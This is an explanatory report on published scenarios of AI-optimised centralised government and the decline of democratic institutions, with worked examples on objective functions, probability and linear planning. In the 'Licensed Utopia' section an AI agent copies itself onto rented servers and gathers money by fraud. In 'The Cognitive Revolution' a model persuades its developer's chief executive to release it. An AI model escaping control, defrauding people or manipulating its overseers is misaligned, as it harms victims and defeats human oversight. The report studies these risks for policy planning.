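# Scenarios of AI-optimised centralised government and the decline of democratic institutions

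## What do these scenarios describe, and how should they be read?

AI-optimised centralised government is a possible future that policy institutes and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to write about. In it, a very small group controls the most capable AI systems and uses them to run a society. The systems collect data on the population and compute which policies would best meet the goals this group chose. Elections, parliaments and courts may all still exist but decide little. Much of the writing on the subject consists of scenarios, or accounts of how such a future could come about.

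The plots differ, but a composite shows the common core. Picture a country of thirty million people.

1. Two companies own the only AI systems good enough to do most office work. Everyone else in the country rents from them.
2. The tax office hands its casework to one of these systems. The hospitals follow, then the benefits agency and the police. Costs fall and waiting times shrink. Over eight years the staff who knew how to do the work by hand retire, and by then no ministry can leave its contract without closing its doors.
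3. Ministers start asking the system to compare policies. A few of them sit down with the company's directors and agree on a formula: so much weight for economic growth, so much for health, so much for public order. From then on the cabinet adopts whatever scores best, since anything else looks on paper like choosing a worse result.
4. Elections take place on time. A new party wins one, and its ministers inherit the same contract, the same formula and no staff who could work out an alternative. Judges review decisions whose reasons they cannot reconstruct.
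5. Eventually most people want out. But a strike no longer stops anything, because machines do the work, and the same system directs the police.

Nobody in this story stages a coup, and the first three steps look like good housekeeping to the people who take them.

### Terms

A system that does most office work comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* applies the term to systems that outperform humans on most tasks. The AI owner is the person or small group with final say over what the leading systems do, regardless of legal title. This includes a minister who can give the company orders but excludes a small shareholder.

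In step 3 the cabinet practises data-driven optimisation: it chooses policies by computing which option scores best on a stated goal, using data about the population. The formula that turns outcomes into a single score is the objective function. A simple one multiplies each forecast effect by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × effect on growth) + (w₂ × effect on health) + (w₃ × effect on order)

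Suppose policy A raises growth by 4 points and lowers health by 1, while policy B raises growth by 1 and health by 3, and neither affects public order. With every weight at 1, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so B wins. If the weight on growth is doubled, A wins by 7 to 5 on the same data. Whoever set the weights made the political choice before the computing began, and anything left out of the formula has no effect on the result.

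Algocracy is government in which algorithms make or tightly shape public decisions. Centralised governance is rule in which one body makes most important decisions and no other body can block or remove it. Either can exist without the other. A town council may let an algorithm allocate school places and still be voted out at the next election, and many kings ruled centrally without algorithms. The imaginary country has both. It loses the working power of its democratic institutions, which here means elections, legislatures, courts, a free press and an accountable civil service taken together.

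The rulers of such a government would defend their rule by pointing to its results. Political theorists call a right to rule based on good results output legitimacy, and one based on citizens' participation input legitimacy. Minorities can lose out under either, since a majority can outvote them and a good average can hide a bad outcome for them. Minorities here are groups marked by ethnicity, religion, belief, disability or another trait that are too small or too weak to win votes alone.

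In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in saying that an actor has power if it can "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They define power concentration as a shift of control over major decisions to very few people whom others cannot check. They call it "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables a small group to gain the power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The third condition is close to what other writers call lock-in, a situation that the losers can no longer reverse by any available means. A government that a general strike could bring down has therefore not achieved lock-in, however much it controls.

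### What this future is not

The danger in the composite country comes from AI systems that obey people, whereas in one well-known group of AI scenarios the systems escape human control and pursue goals that no human chose. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, treats these dangers separately, with one warning about humanity losing control of AI and another about power gathering around the owners of models, chips and data centres. The distinction matters for alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In its notes on method, CFG counts alignment as solved when a technique robustly makes AI systems share their *developer's* goals, so engineers could fully meet that standard and still give one developer the means to carry out all five steps.

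The border does blur, because an owner who leaves more and more decisions to the system may eventually be unable to take them back. In late 2026, writers on AI safety argued about a deliberate version of this, called "handover". According to thezvi's *AI #197*, many of them now expect strong pressure towards handover once anyone builds AI far more capable than people.

These scenarios differ from an ordinary dictatorship that buys surveillance software. A dictator with face-recognition cameras still needs generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom may turn on him, and a population that works and serves in the army. Stead and Hobbs list the end of that dependence as one route to entrenchment. Loyal AI systems could do the work of the ruling coalition, and automation could strip ordinary people of the bargaining power that their labour and cooperation give them. It is therefore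 more useful to ask who could still stop the regime by refusing to cooperate than to measure how much software it uses.

### How planners build a scenario

Planners use the word "scenario" to mean a coherent account of a possible future, written to test plans and not assigned a probability. The oil company Shell writes scenarios about energy, and climate scientists write them about how societies may develop. CFG drew on both when it built its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, and it published enough about its method that its work can serve as an example.

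The planner begins with critical uncertainties: questions whose answers nobody knows and which would change today's decisions. CFG's team listed 25 and cut them to nine, keeping those that were as causally independent of one another as possible. Each got a definition that someone could check. The nine ask whether

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps;
- AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold;
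- guardrails prevent large-scale misuse;
- a robust alignment technique exists;
- the United States leads China by less than a year;
- a single developer leads all others by at least a year;
- anyone can download very large models;
- the American and Chinese governments have each launched a huge project to win an AI race;
- at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have bound themselves to limit AI development.

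The next step is morphological analysis, a method for handling many uncertainties at once. CFG used nine yes-or-no questions, which give 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers, most of them useless. The team removed inconsistent combinations by checking answers in pairs and triplets instead of judging all 512 combinations individually. For example, it removed 128 combinations by ruling out an AI arms race in a world where AI cannot speed up AI research, because governments would then probably not treat AI as a national security priority.

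Besides inconsistent scenarios, CFG dropped those in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable list, not because it considered such scenarios unlikely. The team then grouped the remaining scenarios into clusters and kept the total to about ten so as not to overwhelm readers. The share of these scenarios that go badly is therefore no guide to how likely a bad outcome is.

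CFG then wrote the scenarios year by year, with comments from 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government. CFG had first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought rival powers might settle into a long, wary stand-off, so the published version includes both endings.

To make its results easier to follow, CFG sorts them along two axes. The first is speed, where either AI takes over AI research and progress becomes rapid, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is concentration, where either one dominant actor leads development or several compete. CFG describes five scenarios, each with two endings. One possibility it imagines in a world of moderate progress is a handful of firms that even governments cannot challenge, so its scenarios don't limit rule by a few AI owners to rapid, centralised development. The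 concentration axis also measures only who develops AI. A single developer that courts can still fine and break up has a monopoly but does not govern.

A larger gap for this report is that none of the nine questions is about parliaments, courts or the press. Elections appear only in the definition of misuse, which includes election results that AI might shift by more than 3%. CFG also left out mass job loss, which it treated as a consequence of other things. When one of its stories describes what happens to a political system, that part rests on the writers' judgement and the experts' comments, and the consistency check did not cover it.

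These scenarios are useful to planners mainly because they show decision points. Several CFG stories share an opening and then diverge at a single event, which shows where a choice could matter. The composite country has decision points too. At step 2, the tax office could have kept enough trained staff to run the service by hand, and at step 3, parliament could have insisted on voting on the weights. A safeguard that helps in several scenarios is more valuable than one that helps only in a particular scenario.

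### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, preferring that policymakers take each possibility seriously on its own terms. Readers tend to assign likelihoods anyway, and they tend to set them too high. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some judged the chance of a break, while others judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break. The second group gave the higher figure, which cannot be right, since every future with an invasion and a break is also a future with a break. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to picture, and people mistake ease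 of picturing for likelihood. A good scenario contains many such reasons, which make its events easy to picture too.

The cure is multiplication. Give each of the five steps in the composite a 70% chance, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Each step on its own then looks more likely than not. The whole chain has a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%.

This calculation is correct only if each figure is conditional, so the 70% for step 3 must be its chance *given that steps 1 and 2 have already happened*. People often forget this and estimate each step as if from today. But the steps affect one another. Once every ministry depends on the system, for example, government by score becomes easier to slide into. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance given its predecessors, the chance of the whole chain is 46%. Estimating each step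 from today can also make the total too high, because visible dependence might provoke a backlash that makes the later steps harder.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead. A sceptic who splits the same story into ten steps and leaves each at 70% gets under 3%, but finer steps should each have a higher probability. A single story is nearly always less likely than it feels, but the general outcome it illustrates may be more likely than the story, because other routes can lead there. The 17% would be the chance of this one route. If two other routes each had a 5% chance of leading to the same outcome, and none of the three overlapped, the outcome would have a 27% chance.

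### What AI can do in late 2026

Parts of step 1 can be measured today. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, by value, at 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and they report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The supply of computing is therefore already concentrated in a few companies, but these figures don't show whether the AI systems are good enough.

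The best AI models can now finish well-defined tasks that take a person about a working week, according to press accounts of tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). They do worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with people still central to the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own figure, its model Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's research and development.

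These numbers can be compared with CFG's threshold of a threefold speed-up in AI research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. That is below the threshold, though benchmark scores are only a rough measure of the pace of research. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do because they favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show the systems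 completing much shorter tasks. This matters for step 3 because much of what a cabinet does, such as weighing a benefits reform against a tax cut, has no answer that a machine could mark. Success at coding is therefore weak evidence that AI could do a cabinet's work well, though a cabinet might hand it over anyway.

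## Which scenario studies contain such a future, and how does it come about?

Writers imagined rule by the owners of an AI system long before any system could do a week's office work. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about a secret team inside a technology company that builds an AI called Prometheus. The team uses it to earn money, first through small online jobs and then by making films. The profits pay for new companies with better products than their rivals, and for news channels that viewers trust because the reporting is good. The team then uses that trust to promote politicians who favour a smaller state, while its companies pay for the services the state gives up. National governments gradually lose their power and the team ends up running the planet, though most people live better than before.

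Tegmark meant this as a thought experiment, and he let the team's plan succeed with almost no setbacks. Later studies have kept its order of events, which runs from money to services to politics without a coup. They disagree mostly about whether a company, a government or a committee drawn from both owns the system at the end.

### Private Algocracy

*The Future of Government 2030+* (Vesnic-Alujevic, Stoermer and colleagues, 2019), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), contains one of the fullest versions in which companies end up in power, called "Private Algocracy". Between November 2017 and March 2018, after a trial in Brussels, local partners ran half-day workshops in Austria, Ireland, Malta, Poland, Spain and Sweden. More than 150 members of the public, working in 20 groups, made up stories about dealing with government in 2030 and beyond. The JRC team grouped the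 assumptions behind these stories, rebuilt them into four scenarios and asked foresight experts to criticise the drafts.

Private Algocracy partly reflects what worried Europeans at the time. It is much more about personal data than about intelligent machines, and the workshops ended in the month when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook data without permission.

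The team's history of this future runs roughly as follows.

1. In the first decade of the century, governments expand video surveillance and wiretapping to fight terrorism. Social media then gather records of people's habits and opinions on a few central platforms.
2. From the early 2020s, American and Chinese technology companies buy up promising start-ups. Each offers so many linked services that a customer can leave only by replacing every digital tool at once.
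3. In 2023 Alphabet, Amazon, Yahoo, Facebook and eBay merge. The Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent do the same a little later, and Europe becomes a market for the two giants to fight over.
4. Governments are deep in debt and can't build digital infrastructure themselves, so they privatise it and hand most public services to the platforms.
5. In 2027 Europe adopts a version of China's social credit system, which scores people on their behaviour. It rewards approved conduct and looks for early signs of terrorism and unrest. Three years later everyone carries a microchip with an electronic identity.

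By then managers from the digital companies have replaced traditional politicians. The companies' platforms make political decisions automatically, using data about the population, and outsiders cannot see how. People still vote, but for whomever an app suggests, a habit that Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues call "Tinder politics". Otherwise the system infers what citizens want from the data they leave behind. After 2050 the state may become unnecessary.

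Ordinary people get efficient services and a minimum income, which the companies support because they need customers with money to spend. To receive public health care, people must eat well and take supervised exercise. Most people work freelance on short contracts, and many are lonely.

The story depends too much on the fourth step. Debt explains why a ministry would buy services from a platform, and Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues add that the companies corrupt many politicians, but they don't explain why courts and voters would then let company managers replace the ministers. They also don't say what the platforms' formula maximises, apart from general remarks about efficiency and keeping consumers solvent.

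Before writing any of the four scenarios, the team assumed that democracy would remain in one form or another and that no extreme disruption would occur. Elections continue in Private Algocracy because of that assumption, so their survival is not evidence that a company in charge would leave them alone.

### The same technology under other governments

The three sister scenarios change the politics while keeping much of the technology. In "Super Collaborative Government", AI tracks social problems in real time, simulates the effects of alternative decisions and delivers services before people apply for them. This is data-driven optimisation on a scale comparable to Private Algocracy. But citizens own their data and choose who may use it, officials combine the system's analysis with their own judgement, and more than 80% of voters take part in national elections. The political difference comes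 from who controls the data and who makes the final decision. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues question whether anyone could combine so many opinions into a collective choice. Doing so would require someone to decide how to weigh them.

Like Private Algocracy, "DIY Democracy" starts from a weak state and very rich companies, but in this scenario people organise their own schooling and other services through local groups and online networks. From 2028 many towns let citizens vote directly or appoint delegates whom they can replace at any time. The companies still have great influence over national governments, but they haven't become the only supplier of services. This contrast weakens the claim that a poor state leads to company rule. However, people in areas with fewer skills and weaker communities may get much worse services under DIY Democracy.

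In "Over-Regulatocracy", the state owns the system. After a series of data scandals, the European Parliament draws up a plan in 2024 to nationalise the big platforms. Governments also take over the media and automate the writing of laws, and Parliament passes 573 laws in a single year. Taxes on data and robots pay for a basic income and good public services, but the procedures for using them are so complicated that many people give up. In some countries, fewer than 15% of people vote. The rules were first meant to protect citizens, but as the automated system kept revising them, they came to protect the state instead, which the governments had never planned.

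The JRC returned to the subject in June 2026, this time with about 90 experts instead of the public. *Futures of EU democracy* (Dujardin, Goran and colleagues, 2026) again contains four scenarios, which the EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026) summarises. In "Big tech power grab", technology companies turn into corporate states, the EU serves their interests and citizens live under total observation. In "Technocratic government overreach", selected experts hold executive power instead of elected politicians. In a third scenario, "Citizen pushback", citizens win back some control after decades of growing company power and democratic decline. This is possible only if people keep enough bargaining power, which means that lock-in never happened.

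### Big AI and Silicon Blackmail

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published that July by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. In the "Big AI" scenario, companies gain power by a different route, which doesn't require AI to be smarter than people. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, become reliable enough for office work but still need human oversight.

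In the story, people start using AI agents for ordinary work in late 2025. AI companies are running out of internet training data, so they give customers discounts in return for records of how they use the agents. The records help improve the agents, which attracts more customers. Newcomers can't afford the computing power, and investors stop backing them. After several mergers, three American companies control about 85% of the global market for advanced AI by mid-2027. Customers report productivity gains of 40% to 70% in knowledge work and have little reason to leave, even where they still could.

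That 85% market share is a detail of the plot. CFG made numerical projections only for the computing power used in training and the automation of AI research.

In one of the two endings, "Silicon Blackmail", the three companies realise how much leverage they have. They first raise prices and change contract terms to get more of their customers' data. When the EU tries to tighten its rules on training data in late 2027, the companies jointly warn that they may have to reduce their services or leave Europe. The warning is partly true, because separate versions for Europe would be expensive. Large European businesses warn of lost jobs. After months of talks, the EU weakens its proposals in return for small concessions, and its officials present the result as a victory.

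Several American states then propose audits and bias tests for AI systems used in hiring and lending. The companies threaten to leave those states and offer to expand in friendlier ones. Özcan and colleagues call the states' position a prisoner's dilemma, and some invented numbers show why. Say the rules are worth 2 to each state:

| | The other states pass the rules | The other states refuse |
|---|---|---|
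| This state passes the rules | 2 | −3 |
| This state refuses | 3 | 0 |

A state that acts alone gains 2 but loses services worth 5, which leaves it at −3. A state that refuses while the others act attracts new investment worth 3. Each state does better by refusing, whether or not the others act, so they all refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if they all acted. A federal law would solve the problem by binding all the states, so the companies' lobbying in Washington also matters in this scenario. Their lobbyists warn that strong action could disrupt services and ruin any administration politically.

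By 2029, elections still take place, the opposition still speaks and civil liberties are mostly intact, but legislators avoid laws that might provoke the companies. Many executives mean well and believe that regulation would hold back useful products. Most people appreciate the services and accept the arrangement.

Silicon Blackmail does not meet all three conditions that Stead and Hobbs set for extreme power concentration. The companies can block a law, but they don't govern the country, and nothing in the story stops governments from building an alternative over ten or twenty years. The scenario resembles the second step in the composite country of thirty million people, when no ministry can leave its contract. Someone would still have to go from blocking laws to running society by a formula.

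The version of the story on CFG's website ends differently. There the American president acts first, in early 2027, with an order that stops cloud companies from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The order deprives Europe of its main alternative to American systems. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and heavier penalties, and two American companies suspend their European business. When the remaining three hint that they may leave too, Brussels refuses to give in. Within weeks American firms begin to pause their operations across the EU, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

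So the European institutions surrender in one version and resist in the other, and they suffer badly in both. Their decision under pressure matters less than whether they have another supplier. The website's other ending, "The Agent Economy", supports this reading. In it, a European company called NimbusAI trains a competitive model on a European computing cluster, and American lobbying in Brussels fails. One big American company leaves and four stay, presumably because leaving would now hand customers to a rival. The threat that closes down services in "Silicon Blackmail" here mainly hurts the company that makes it.

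### When states and committees hold the system

Governments take the lead in CFG's "Arms Race". In 2026 the American president secretly brings three AI companies and the state together in a defence project known to about 200 people. The government and the companies deny that it exists, and other staff are told vague lies. China merges its own AI companies into a consortium under state direction. Once both projects are an open secret, Congress holds hearings but learns very little, and protesters demanding transparency achieve almost nothing.

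Neither government in this story sets out to optimise society. Parliamentary control weakens because legislators don't know about the project and so can't supervise it. The public gets little in return. In one ending the two countries go to war; in the other they reach an uneasy truce, and governments then restrict commercial AI so severely that markets crash.

"Licensed Utopia", by contrast, begins with a safety measure. An AI agent named Nova has copied itself onto rented servers and collected about $140,000, mostly by fraud. This frightens governments into cooperating, and researchers later find ways to keep advanced systems under control. A treaty then allows companies to build the most capable systems only under licence. Licensed companies must accept audits and inspections, pay a fee and a 25% tax, and stay below a capability limit that treaty countries review every year. The countries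 share the revenue according to population and need.

Only a few companies manage to complete the licensing paperwork. They bring new medicines and faster growth, and the world economy eventually expands by 7% a year, but many people worry about how much power the licensees are gaining. After a failed attempt to steal a model, governments suspend new licences, which also shields the existing companies from competition. When the EU proposes to keep the underlying models in public facilities, the licensees respond by pointing to the growth they have produced. They have gained some of the bargaining power of the firms in Silicon Blackmail, but by following the rules. Governments can still withdraw a licence or lower the limit, so development is concentrated but stays under public control as long as they are willing to use those powers.

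In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the United States slows down and concentrates its computing power in a single project with outside supervision. Researchers get alignment right, and the resulting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, obeys a small oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The committee releases AI to the public, and rapid growth follows. But the committee holds power over everyone's future and could have chosen otherwise. The good outcome depends on the restraint of a handful of people, a political problem the scenario barely addresses.

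In "The Cognitive Revolution", part of CFG's "Take-off" scenario, even the owners of AI lose influence, and it becomes hard to say who owns the systems in any useful sense. The president, worried about the power building up inside the leading company, asks its chief executive to release its best model. He resists until the model persuades him. By 2030, people at the top of organisations mostly approve what AI systems recommend, because they have learned that the systems are nearly always right.

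AI then steadies public debate and promotes policies that prevent unrest, while its makers' entertainment businesses draw attention away from politics. Most countries pay a universal basic income. The AI systems regularly consult people but no longer act only in their interest. CFG describes this as democracy evolving. Consultation alone doesn't meet the definition of democratic institutions used for the composite country, which also requires that the people consulted can remove whoever makes the decisions.

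### Scenarios written for security planners

Other studies deal with the balance of power among countries and so address this future only in part. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues set out eight futures for RAND, an American research organisation. They start from a demanding idea of AGI, which RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes as able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of the eight futures. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development may strengthen rivals of the United States, above all China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

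In security scenarios, "centralised" describes how many actors build AGI, and the winner is a country. Most of that country's citizens can still lose their influence, and a losing country can keep a working parliament and courts. These scenarios are therefore little guide to internal politics unless someone also asks who commands the winning system.

The studies do show a pressure that could bring such a future closer. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, urges governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI, or of something far beyond it, within five years. It lists relative economic and military decline as a risk for countries that adopt AI too slowly or badly. That warning gives ministers a reason to hand casework to AI quickly and train fewer people to do it manually.

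The UK Government Office for Science's broader *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which grew out of preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, treats ownership of and access to AI as one of five critical uncertainties. In one of its five scenarios, technology companies control capable but narrow systems, businesses automate work and the public turns against them. This resembles the opening of Big AI, but the scenario ends well before any company governs, which is reasonable for a study that looks only a few years ahead.

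### The accounts side by side

| Scenario | AI owner | Route to power | What remains of democracy | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's Prometheus story (2017) | Secret team in one company | Profits, trusted media, then politics | National governments wither | Company-funded services, better living standards |
| Private Algocracy (2019) | Two merged giants | Mergers, personal data, outsourced services | Voting on an app's advice | Minimum income, health care with conditions |
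| Over-Regulatocracy (2019) | The EU and its governments | Nationalised platforms, automated lawmaking | Elections with very low turnout | Basic income, good services that are hard to obtain |
| Silicon Blackmail, paper (2025) | Three American companies | Threats to withdraw services | Elections and most liberties, but a narrower choice of laws | Useful services, weaker regulation |
| Silicon Blackmail, website (2025) | Five American companies | A presidential order against open models, then threats | EU institutions that resist | Disrupted services in Europe |
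| Arms Race (2025) | Two governments and their AI companies | Secret defence projects | Hearings that reveal little | War, or a truce and an economic slump |
| Licensed Utopia (2025) | A few licensed companies | A safety treaty | Governments that can still set limits | Growth, new medicines, shared revenue |
| The Cognitive Revolution (2025) | Increasingly, no human owner | Leaders who defer to AI | Consultation | Basic income and abundance |
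| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | A committee of officials and company leaders | One national project | Dependence on the committee's restraint | Rapid growth |
| Big tech power grab (2026) | Corporate states | The growth of technology companies | An EU that serves the companies | Life under total observation |

Almost every writer assumes that latecomers can't catch up, because they lack chips, data, customers or a licence. The scenarios depend heavily on this assumption. If a country could get a system nearly as good from a second supplier within a few months, the threats in Silicon Blackmail would fail and the merged giants of Private Algocracy would have to compete. Most writers also assume that those who control a system gain power over those who depend on it, and that whoever controls the best system will stay in control of it. The Cognitive Revolution is the main exception to the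 last assumption.

The stories contain much less about optimisation. Private Algocracy has automated political decisions but no stated goal. In Silicon Blackmail, the companies want weaker regulation and have no programme for society. No one in these stories debates how to weigh health against growth.

The accounts conflict on whether open models spread power. In Big AI, closing them off leaves customers without alternatives. In CFG's "Decentralised Mayhem", a company publishes a powerful model to spread power, but other people strip out its safeguards and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Small businesses then have to buy protection from the makers of closed systems, which gives the big suppliers new customers. Whether openness helps seems to depend on how well a society can defend itself before the release.

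The scenarios also require very different levels of technology. The companies in Big AI gain their veto with agents that still make mistakes, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* commands a superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon can dismiss the committee scenario for now, but that doubt is no reason to dismiss Silicon Blackmail.

These accounts are not independent of one another. CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write *AI 2027*, for advice or comments, along with one person from RAND and three from the Canadian centre that held the national security workshop. The acknowledgement doesn't mean that any of them endorsed the scenarios, and expert review is good practice, but people who read each other's drafts tend to share assumptions. The two European studies also come from a single laboratory, though its 2019 report drew its raw material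 from members of the public.

### Predictions that have met their dates

The 2019 study gave dates for events in its scenarios, and several of those dates have passed without the events happening. Alphabet, Amazon, Yahoo, Facebook and eBay did not merge in 2023, and neither did the three Chinese companies. The UN General Assembly did not vote in 2022 to extend the EU's data protection law worldwide, as it does in Super Collaborative Government. The EU did not start nationalising digital platforms in 2024. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues also repeated a forecast that China's social credit system would become compulsory in 2020. China has built blacklists and many local schemes, but no single compulsory score for every citizen.

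These misses are evidence against the plots more than against the general worry. Concentration did come, as Stead and Hobbs' figures on chips and computing capacity show, but without a grand merger. Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia, two of the leaders in those figures, appears in the merger that the 2019 team imagined. A safeguard aimed only at mergers, as that plot would have suggested, would have missed much of what happened.

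One of CFG's scenarios, "The Plateau", already looks wrong after only fifteen months. In it, progress in AI capabilities has flattened by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's tests of the best models, even after allowing for those models' weakness at work that calls for judgement.

The evidence does not yet show whether Big AI or the faster Take-off is more accurate. In Big AI, agents have made AI research 50% faster by early 2026 than it was in 2024. In Take-off, the overall gain is also about 50% in mid-2026, because a shortage of computing power limits the benefit of a larger improvement in algorithms. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, but this estimate uses a later baseline and covers only one company, so it can't be used to decide between the two scenarios. A better test will come during 2027, when the leading companies in Take-off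 reach three times their earlier pace of research, while the firms in Big AI shift their focus to products and customers.

Some predictions cannot be checked yet. If an American president had started a secret AI project in 2026, as in Arms Race, the public would not know about it yet. The 85% market share is predicted for mid-2027. Nvidia's similar share of the chip market is not an early confirmation, because chips are a different product and a chip maker that sells to several competing AI companies does not control what their systems do.

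The political predictions in Silicon Blackmail are for dates that have not yet arrived. In the paper version, the EU first gives way in the months after late 2027, and the American states follow in 2028.

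## Can a society be run by optimisation from a centre?

In most of the scenarios, the owner's system forecasts well and finds good policies, and people respond roughly as planned. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could run a country's factories that way, let alone its schools and courts. More recently, AI researchers have tested small parts of the idea on simulated taxpayers and paid volunteers. Computation is less of an obstacle than many critics thought, but choosing the goal and getting honest information remain hard however fast the computers are.

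### Six steps, repeated

Imagine that the cabinet in the country of thirty million wants fewer old people in hospital each winter. Data-driven optimisation would go round this loop:

1. Collect data, such as hospital admissions, prescriptions, heating bills and ages.
2. Predict what would happen under each possible policy, for example a heating grant or more home nursing.
3. Score each forecast with the objective function.
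4. Compute the policy, or mix of policies, with the highest score.
5. Enforce it by moving the money, assigning the nurses and sending out the letters.
6. Measure the next winter's admissions, correct the forecasts and start again.

Step 2 is harder than ordinary forecasting because the ministry's records come from years without a heating grant, and people may change their habits once they have one. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in old data can break down when the policy changes. Step 6 can correct such a mistake if it shows up in the data. But if nobody measures loneliness, the loop can run for twenty years without anyone at the centre noticing that loneliness has risen.

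The publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a similar loop in 2013, under the name "algorithmic regulation". He wanted governments to agree on an outcome, measure it in real time, let algorithms adjust the rules, and check from time to time that the algorithms still worked. Strether (2014), in *Premature optimization is the root of all evil*, called this "a horrible idea" and used St. Louis County, Missouri, as his test case. The imaginary country can no longer carry out O'Reilly's last step, because no ministry there has staff able to do it.

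### A plan small enough to work out by hand

Step 4 has exact mathematics behind it. The simplest version is the linear programme, a problem in which the score and all the limits are weighted sums. Here is one for a town that offers two health services:

| | Cost | Nurse-days | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic session | £2,000 | 1 | 4 |
| One round of home visits | £1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Weekly limit | £100,000 | 80 | |

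If x is the number of clinic sessions and y the number of home-visit rounds, the town wants to

maximise 4x + 5y

while keeping 2x + y ≤ 100 (thousands of pounds) and x + 2y ≤ 80 (nurse-days).

A town that runs only clinics runs out of money after 50 sessions and scores 200. One that offers only home visits runs out of nurses after 40 rounds and also scores 200. The best plan uses all the money and all the nurses. Solving 2x + y = 100 and x + 2y = 80 gives 40 sessions and 20 rounds, for a score of 260.

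The shadow price of a limit is the amount by which the best score would rise if the limit were one unit looser. Another £1,000 would raise the score to 261 and another nurse-day would raise it to 262, so the shadow prices are 1 point per £1,000 and 2 points per nurse-day. An agency nurse who charges £1,500 a day is worth hiring, because she would add 2 points and spending the £1,500 elsewhere would add only 1.5. Shadow prices also let the centre delegate decisions. Suppose a proposed telephone advice shift costs £3,000, takes one nurse-day and adds 4 points. A local manager can reject it without recalculating the whole plan, because it would use resources worth 5 points.

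The best plan does not change in proportion to the weights. If the cabinet cuts the points for a home-visit round from 5 to 3, the best plan stays the same. But a further cut from 2.1 to 1.9 switches it to 50 clinic sessions and no home visits, so a change of 0.2 points would leave housebound patients with no service.

### The argument about planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without prices, planners can't tell whether a railway is worth the steel that goes into it.

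Linear programming provides a partial answer. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented it in 1939 while helping a plywood trust divide work among its machines. It produces shadow prices, which are calculated without a market, something Mises thought impossible. But the calculation depends on a table of data that someone first has to fill in correctly.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had already suggested, in 1936 and 1937, that planners could do without the full table. They would announce prices, tell managers to treat them as given, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything that piled up. Three decades later he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age and thought a computer could find the right prices faster.

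In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of mathematics if a single mind had all the facts, but he denied that society ever faces that problem, because nobody has them all. Teaching American History, a website of historical documents, describes the essay as partly a rebuttal to Lange. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shipper knows which boat will sail half empty. Such knowledge changes daily, and much of it never reaches a statistical office. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, though few know why. Hayek credited the price system with making possible a "coördinated utilization of resources" based on divided knowledge.

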